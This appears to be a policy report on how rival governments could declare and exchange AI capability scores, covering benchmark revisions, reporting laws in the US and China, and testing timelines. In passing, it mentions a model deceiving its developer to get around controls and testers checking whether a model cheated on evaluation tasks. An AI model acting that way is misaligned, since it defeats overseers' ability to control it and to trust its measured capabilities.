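Sarma and colleagues note that leading benchmarks often saturate within two years of release, and that some lose value sooner because their questions end up in training data. With yearly reports, a rival might get two useful scores from a test before the test needed replacing. GPT-5.6 Sol failed to beat AISI's hardest network, but less than five months later the network was beaten in every completed run. Later models can't improve on that success rate, so AISI would have to compare cost or speed, or add active defenders, to show an improvement.

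On October 27, 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) released the fifth version of its Intelligence Index, less than ten months after the fourth. It dropped three tests, added two, and replaced or revised three others. One revision corrected faulty questions and removed those that models had saturated. On the new version, the best closed model led the best open-weight model by 12 points, up from 3.

The choice of tests probably explains much of that change. A government that declared one score on the old version and another on the new might suddenly seem to have gained or lost several months against its rival. Artificial Analysis launched a separate Progress Index at the same time, meant to track capability on one continuous scale.

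On a continuous scale, a model's score can change even if the model does not. According to Globaia, Epoch AI recalculates its whole index as it adds models and benchmarks, so earlier scores can shift by a few points. Lee reported scores of 166 for GPT-6 Astra and 164 for Claude Fable 5.1. By late October, Mantell and Stewart reported 166 for Fable 5.1, and by November Astra's score was 169. A rival that mistook Astra's 3-point rise for progress would have credited it with two and a half months of improvement, though the model may not have changed.

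This shift also makes the November record harder to interpret. Epoch AI had fitted its trend to scores from September 1. If recalculating the scores after that date added 3 points to Fable 5.2's score, as it may have done to Astra's, half of Fable 5.2's 6-point lead over the trend came from the change in the scale.

Epoch AI has also changed how it calculates the index, moving to a Bayesian model, which combines prior assumptions with test results. Barry (2026) explains in *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* that the change gives better-justified uncertainty estimates and allows direct comparisons between models. This kind of improvement helps researchers, but two governments would need to agree in advance when to adopt it.

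METR revised its time-horizon measure in January 2026. Version 1.1 increased the number of tasks from 170 to 228 and more than doubled the number that take a person over eight hours. METR lowered its estimates for some older models and raised them for some newer ones, which made the trend steeper. Epoch AI specified version 1.1 when it tested whether progress had accelerated, and a state declaring a score would need to be at least as specific about the measure it used.

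Governments could avoid most of the confusion by declaring the results for each task as well as the total, so that either side could recalculate an old score on a new scale. After a test is revised, they could also run one or two older models on both versions and declare scores on both for a year. Neither step helps with a saturated test, because when a model completes every task, its results don't show how much harder a task it could have completed.

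### A precedent from computer exports

The United States has repeatedly had to raise a limit based on computing performance. In the 1990s, it restricted exports of powerful computers according to their speed in MTOPS, or millions of theoretical operations per second. In 1998, exporters had to notify the government before selling a computer above 2,000 MTOPS to countries such as China and Russia. Ordinary business machines soon approached that speed. The government announced five increases between July 1999 and January 2002, which raised the limit to 190,000 MTOPS.

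Reporting delay made the problem worse. Congress at first required a wait of 180 days before an increase in the limit took effect, and later shortened it to 60 days, so a new limit could be nearly out of date when it began. In 2006, the government replaced MTOPS with another measure, partly because MTOPS was a poor measure of clusters of linked processors. It then had to keep raising the limit under the new measure.

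Officials wanted the export limit to pick out unusually powerful machines, so it had to rise as computers improved. A fixed trigger, such as requiring a report on any model that scores above 170, would also have to rise as models improved. A threshold based on danger would not need to rise for that reason, because if a model can design a biological weapon, that ability is no less dangerous when ten other models have it too.

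### Level, gap or threshold

How much error matters also depends on what the rival wants to know: the other state's capability level, the gap between the two states, or whether the other state has crossed a particular threshold.

When a rival must judge what the other state could do now, as after an intrusion, it needs to know that state's capability level, and all the growth since the score was measured counts as error. A general index is also a weak guide to any one skill. In Lee's figures, GPT-6 Astra led in mathematics with 170, but in software engineering it scored 164 against Fable 5.1's 167. A rival worried about intrusion would do better with a four-month-old intrusion score than with a general score from last week.

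The gap between two states' scores matters to governments deciding whether to speed up their own programs. If both declared scores describe the same day, the gap between them goes out of date slowly, because both states' scores keep rising. If one state gains 14 points a year and the other 12, the gap changes by only 1.3 points in eight months. But each government knows its own current score, and officials will be tempted to compare it with the other state's old one.

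Two governments that each compare their own current score with the other's old one can get opposite impressions of the gap between them. Suppose the United States scores 170 today and China scores 160.7, which puts the United States 9.3 points, or eight months, ahead. If the latest reports are eight months old, they show the United States at 160.7 and China at 151.3. American officials who compare their current score with China's reported one see a lead of 18.7 points, about twice the real one. Chinese officials who do the same see no gap. The Americans may become complacent, or Chinese leaders may act on a parity that doesn't exist, even though both governments reported honestly. Reporting scores for a common date would fix this, as long as officials also use their own score from that date.

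A rival that cares only about a threshold can often accept much older scores. As with nuclear material, the interval can depend on how far the state is from the danger. If the dangerous level is known, the longest safe cycle in months is

12 × (threshold − score) / yearly growth − delay.

With a threshold of 190, growth of 14 points a year and a two-month delay, a state scoring 174 could wait up to 11.7 months between reports. A state scoring 185 would have to report every 2.3 months. At 188, no cycle would be short enough, and the rival would need a trigger or a right to re-test. If growth doubled to 28 points a year, the state at 174 would have to report every 4.9 months. A sudden jump in capability could make any of these schedules too slow, so the cycle should be shorter than the formula allows.

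Nobody knows where on a general index such a threshold would lie. AISI could see the contrast between GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra only because it ran the attack itself. Two governments could avoid the problem by declaring whether any of their models can complete a named task. Sarma and colleagues suggest thresholds of this kind for deciding when to revise national plans, such as a model completing a several-week software project by itself.

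Once a state has reported that one of its models can do a task, that answer hardly goes out of date, because the state can keep a copy of the model. The state could then stop reporting on that task and have its testers work on the tasks its models still fail, since those are the answers that go out of date.

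## Whether a government can learn of a change and test it in time

The calculations above assume a reporting delay of one or two months. In that time, a company has to notice that its model has improved and tell its government. Officials then have to test the model or check the company's tests, approve the result's release to a rival government, and send it. Private companies make most of the improvements, so a government that hears nothing from them may still stand by an old score in good faith.

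### Noticing the gain

A company knows when it has finished a training run, but it may take much longer to find out what the new model can do. OpenAI issued its warning about Astra after only a few days of tests, but its staff were testing a new model specifically for that danger. One of GPT-4's testers told the Financial Times in 2025 that some of the model's dangerous capabilities were discovered only two months into testing.

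A gain from better use of an old model is easier to miss, because there is no new training run to lead anyone to retest the model. In May 2022, Kojima and colleagues reported in *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners* that adding "Let's think step by step" to the prompt raised an OpenAI model's score on a set of arithmetic problems from 17.7 to 78.7 percent. OpenAI had been selling the model for about two months. A government that had declared the lower score would have learned from an academic paper that its declaration was out of date.

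Customers who build a better scaffold usually don't have to tell the developer. The developer can find some of the resulting capability gains by rerunning a fixed set of tests on its older models whenever it adopts a new scaffold for its latest one. These reruns cost little, but the laws described below don't require them.

### What companies must tell their governments

#### California and New York

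California's SB 53 covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and places its heaviest duties on developers with revenue above $500 million a year. According to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), these companies must publish a summary of their risk assessments and the results by the time they deploy a new model or a "substantially modified version" of an existing one. They must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use. These summaries need not include test scores, and are due every three months or on another reasonable schedule that the company chooses and communicates in writing.

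Each company explains in its published framework how it decides whether a model has been substantially modified. A new scaffold doesn't change the model's weights, so a company could reasonably conclude that it doesn't need to file a new report. More test-time compute doesn't count toward the law's threshold either, because the threshold covers only training, including fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. The company might still include a capability gain from either change in its quarterly summaries if it has assessed the risk of its own staff using the improved system, but otherwise it may have nothing to summarize.

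SB 53 sets shorter deadlines for incidents, which must be reported within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. But a rise in capability does not count as an incident. Most of the law's definition requires actual harm, and the main exception is a model that deceives its developer to get around controls.

The federal government would have to declare the score, but it might never see the quarterly summaries. One clause of SB 53 allows state officials to forward incident and whistleblower reports to the federal government, but it does not mention the summaries. Another clause restricts the summaries to personnel with "a specific need to know".

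New York's RAISE Act handles this better. The governor signed the final amendments on March 27, 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, and the law takes effect on January 1, 2027. The amending bill, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), copies California's training threshold and quarterly summaries, but a company can depart from the quarterly schedule only if a new state office agrees. That office may share the summaries with other government bodies. Companies have 72 hours to report an incident, and fines can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

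Like California's law, the RAISE Act does not expressly require a company to report a new scaffold or a larger compute budget. But the New York office can consider additional reporting requirements through regulation, so it could try to require these reports without new legislation.

#### The federal government

Federal arrangements focus on the weeks before a release. Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on June 2, 2026, set up a voluntary program under which developers can give the government access to a "covered frontier model" for up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive it. The order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), has the director of the National Security Agency decide which models are covered, using classified tests of their cyber capabilities, so a model that is dangerous only in biology would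 not qualify.

The length of the review changed during drafting. An earlier outline gave the government 90 days, according to Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026), and a May report by New Kerala (2026) mentions pressure for about 14 days.

Officials finished the detailed framework in August but did not publish it. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), which relied on people briefed on the contents, it covers only closed models, and officials encouraged companies to share versions as close to public release as possible. The testers therefore see nearly the same model that customers will get, but perhaps only after the company has used it internally for months. It is also unclear which models count. A second Axios *Scoop* (2026) quotes a source describing the definition as "you know when you're making a new frontier model". Nothing reported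 about the framework would require a company to resubmit a model already on sale when it builds a better scaffold for it.

Older agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI come closer to allowing timely testing. They gave the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the parent of the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), access to major new models before and after release. Testers with continuing access could try later scaffolds themselves. Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that these agreements did not include every frontier company, and that the new program will also have gaps if major developers decline to join.

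Companies may find it hard to decline to join the voluntary program. On June 12, the Commerce Department applied export controls to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, which took them off the market for a time. Two weeks later, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group at the government's request. The Center for American Progress, a think tank critical of the administration, considers the program voluntary in name only in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. This pressure makes companies more likely to take part, but also gives them a reason not to look too hard for dangerous capabilities, since a high score might delay a launch.

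#### China

China's interim measures on generative AI cover services offered to the public and exempt internal use and research, according to Tech Jacks Solutions, so they don't require a Chinese company to report its strongest unreleased model. The Chinese government may learn about such models through informal contacts, which leave no public record.

In China, a service offered to the public must be filed or registered if it could influence opinion or mobilize people. Providers file their algorithms with the central internet regulator and their generative AI services with its provincial branch (Yin, Deng and colleagues, *Cybersecurity 2026*, 2026). An application that only calls a model someone else has filed needs just a lighter local registration. According to AppInChina's *The Complete Guide to China's AIGC Registration*, the application may need a full filing if its provider changes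 the weights or substantially changes the model.

Other rules cover changes made after a service is filed. China's 2022 regulation on recommendation algorithms gives providers ten working days to update their filed information after it changes. Under a technical document from February 2024, which preceded the current national standard, providers were to repeat their own safety assessment after important updates to a model. CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, translated the current standard as *National Standard of the People's Republic of China*. In a note on the translation, CSET doubts that regulators can enforce the standard's stricter parts while companies replace their models so quickly.

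A new scaffold or a larger compute budget would probably not require a new filing unless it changed the service that the provider had described. Even a new filing would reveal little about capability, because the assessments mostly check whether a model produces forbidden content. The number of filings also leaves little time for difficult tests. MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026) reports that 446 services completed national filing in 2025, and Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration issued filing information for generative AI services* (2026) reports that regulators announced another 72 for March and April 2026.

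| Rules | Strongest internal model | New scaffold or more test-time compute on an existing model |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53 (California) | Summary of any risk assessment, normally every three months | Only if the company considers the model substantially modified, or has assessed the risk of using it internally |
| RAISE Act (New York, from January 2027) | The same, on a schedule that the state office must accept if it is not quarterly | The same, unless the office adds a rule |
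| Executive Order 14409 (US) | Voluntary access shortly before release, for models with strong cyber capabilities | No known duty |
| Interim measures and related rules (China) | No duty | Probably only if the filed information changes |

The EU's Code of Practice, by contrast, names both new tools and more test-time compute as possible grounds for an updated report. An American company that has signed the code might therefore have to tell the EU about a gain that it does not have to report to the US government.

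### How long the tests take

The British and American institutes jointly tested an upgraded version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its release in 2024 and published their findings on November 19, four weeks after the release. They warned that their time and resources had been limited. In 2025, CAISI published an evaluation of DeepSeek's models 40 days after the newest, V3.1, came out. CAISI could download the weights without anyone's permission, so little of that delay came from waiting for access.

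METR had about three weeks with OpenAI's o3 before its release in April 2025, which it called a relatively short time. Broader questions take longer. METR spent eleven weeks inside Anthropic in 2026 and could still give only a wide range for the company's speed-up. AISI published its results on Astra nearly 17 weeks after OpenAI announced its own finding, though AISI's report also covered a newer version.

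Publication dates overstate how long testing takes, because papers must also be written and reviewed. The government's handling of GPT-5.6 may be a better guide to how fast officials can act under pressure. OpenAI began the limited preview on June 26, and the administration had cleared a broad launch within 12 days, by July 8. But the administration had seen the company's plans before the preview, and nobody has published what it tested in those 12 days.

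Competition has shortened some tests more than better technology has. The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that OpenAI was giving some testers days to examine new models, compared with six months for GPT-4. A government whose testers had only a week could not have relied on them to make a discovery that took two months, as one did with GPT-4, though a shorter test is not always worse.

Automated testing saves time when the tasks already exist. Inspect, AISI's free testing software, can run many tasks at once and score the answers. With enough chips, ten runs of 100 intrusion tasks, which cost about $10,000 in total, can finish in the time of the slowest single run. But testers can't divide one long attempt between machines. If a model had to write 50 million tokens one after another at 100 a second, the attempt would take almost six days. In practice, many of the tokens are text that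 the model rereads, which is faster than writing.

People are still the slowest part of many tests. Someone has to check whether the model cheated or failed because of a broken task, as METR did with GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. Other AI models can read the records first, but testers then need to check those models' conclusions too. When models complete all the tasks, people have to write harder ones. For one set of 189 tasks, METR collected 563 attempts by skilled people, which took more than 1,500 hours. At an assumed $100 an hour, those attempts would cost more than $150,000 before anyone had tested a model.

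Some tests of AI capability in biology require human volunteers. From June to August 2025, the research group Active Site ran a trial with 153 novices to find out whether AI models helped them with laboratory work. OpenAI released GPT-5 that same summer, so the models in such a trial can be out of date before the results are ready. Two governments could exchange scores from an automated test of computer intrusion within weeks of a change, but they could not get results from a trial like this one that quickly.

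A test may also take longer if its result has to convince outsiders. Under the executive order, the NSA both sets the threshold for a covered model and decides which models meet it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) proposes that federally funded research centers check the process. It says this would take more time and money, but considers the burden manageable because the centers already have cleared staff, secure facilities and defense contracts. Such a check might catch honest mistakes, but a rival state is unlikely to regard an American defense contractor as neutral.

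### Clearing and sending a result

After testing, someone has to approve sharing the score with a rival. In the United States, this could be the slowest step, because the NSA's benchmarking process is classified. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) lists matters that were still unclear in October, including whether the framework prevents the sharing of models with foreign governments. A score reveals much less than a model, but officials would have to settle the same kind of question before sharing it.

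The United States' disclosures about its nuclear weapons show how long other governments can wait to learn of a change when no agreement sets a deadline. It declassified the size of its stockpile in 2010, but later withheld the figures for several years. In October 2021, it released those for 2018, 2019 and 2020 together. The oldest was three years out of date, which mattered little because the stockpile had hardly changed. An AI score released that late would no longer be useful for judging a state's current capabilities.

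New START's notifications were much faster, and most came within five days of a change. Negotiators had agreed beforehand what each message would contain, so officials didn't have to debate whether to release each new figure. Centers in Washington and Moscow that were staffed around the clock exchanged the messages. Two governments could likewise approve the release of a category of AI results in advance, after agreeing on the test, the format and the permitted redactions. Companies would also have to accept those terms, or their lawyers could delay every report.

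No one has carried out all these steps for a declared AI score, but separate cases give a rough idea of the total.

| Step | Fast case | Slow case |
|---|---|---|
| The company notices the gain | About 3 days (Astra) | 2 months (GPT-4) |
| It tells the government | 1 day (Astra, by public announcement) | 3 months (California's schedule) |
| The government tests the model | 12 days (GPT-5.6, from preview to clearance) | 40 days (CAISI on DeepSeek V3.1) |
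| The government clears and sends the result | 5 days (New START) | 3 years (US nuclear stockpile) |

The fast cases add up to three weeks, and the slow ones to more than six months even if clearance is immediate. The two-month delay in the previous section is therefore possible, but only for a government that has prepared for it. With a quarterly summary like California's, the two months could pass before any official heard of the gain.

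Some steps can overlap. Government testers can start on an unfinished version of a model and repeat only the most important tests on the final one, and officials can prepare the declaration while the tests are running. Outside assessors embedded in a company might also notice a gain early, and could tell the government if their terms allowed it.

### What frequent reports would cost

Staff time is the most obvious constraint on testing. In a hypothetical example, a full test of one model takes four people three weeks, or 12 person-weeks. Testing five models every quarter would take 240 person-weeks a year, the work of about five people. Testing them every month would take 720, the work of about 16. Any state with advanced AI can afford the salaries, but few people know enough about both AI and network intrusion, and AI companies want to hire them too.

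Quick screening tests would reduce this work. Google already uses a similar method to decide when an updated model needs a full assessment. If one person can screen a model in half a week with automated tests, screening all five models every month takes 30 person-weeks a year. If ten of the 60 screenings show signs of a gain and lead to full tests, those tests take another 120 person-weeks. The total of 150 is well below the work needed for full tests every quarter, and the government checks each model three times as often.

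Screening also helps with false alarms, which become more common as governments test more often. Suppose six of the ten alarms in the example are due to chance. If a full test wrongly confirms such an alarm 5 percent of the time, the government will send its rival a false report about once every three years. Without the full test, it would send six false reports a year, and the rival would soon stop taking its reports seriously or, worse, conclude that the other side's AI was advancing rapidly.

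Monthly screening will miss some real gains. If each screening has a 20 percent chance of missing a gain, and the misses are independent, only 4 percent of gains will go undetected two months in a row. But the misses may not be independent, because a screening test made up of short tasks may miss an improvement on long tasks every month. The government therefore needs full tests on fixed dates, perhaps twice a year, even when the screening finds nothing.

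Frequent reports can also reveal how a state improved its models. If the state's intrusion score jumps between May and June, a rival can look at which papers and products appeared in those weeks and guess what caused the gain. With half-yearly reports, the rival has many more possible causes to consider. Reporting results for individual tasks reveals even more, since a sudden improvement on only the longest tasks would suggest that engineers had found a better way for the model to keep track of its work.

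To hide such details, a government could declare its score in bands of ten tasks. The rival would lose little information, because chance alone can move a single run on a 100-task test by five tasks or more. The government could send results for individual tasks six months later, by which time other developers may well have found the method themselves.

More testing also sends more information about unreleased models through government computers. The Congressional Research Service warns that concentrating this information could attract attackers. Under the federal framework, according to Axios, models under review would stay in high-security environments with detailed logs of who had used them. For routine screening, officials could run the tests on the company's own machines and take away only the results, so a breach of the government's system would expose the scores but not the model.
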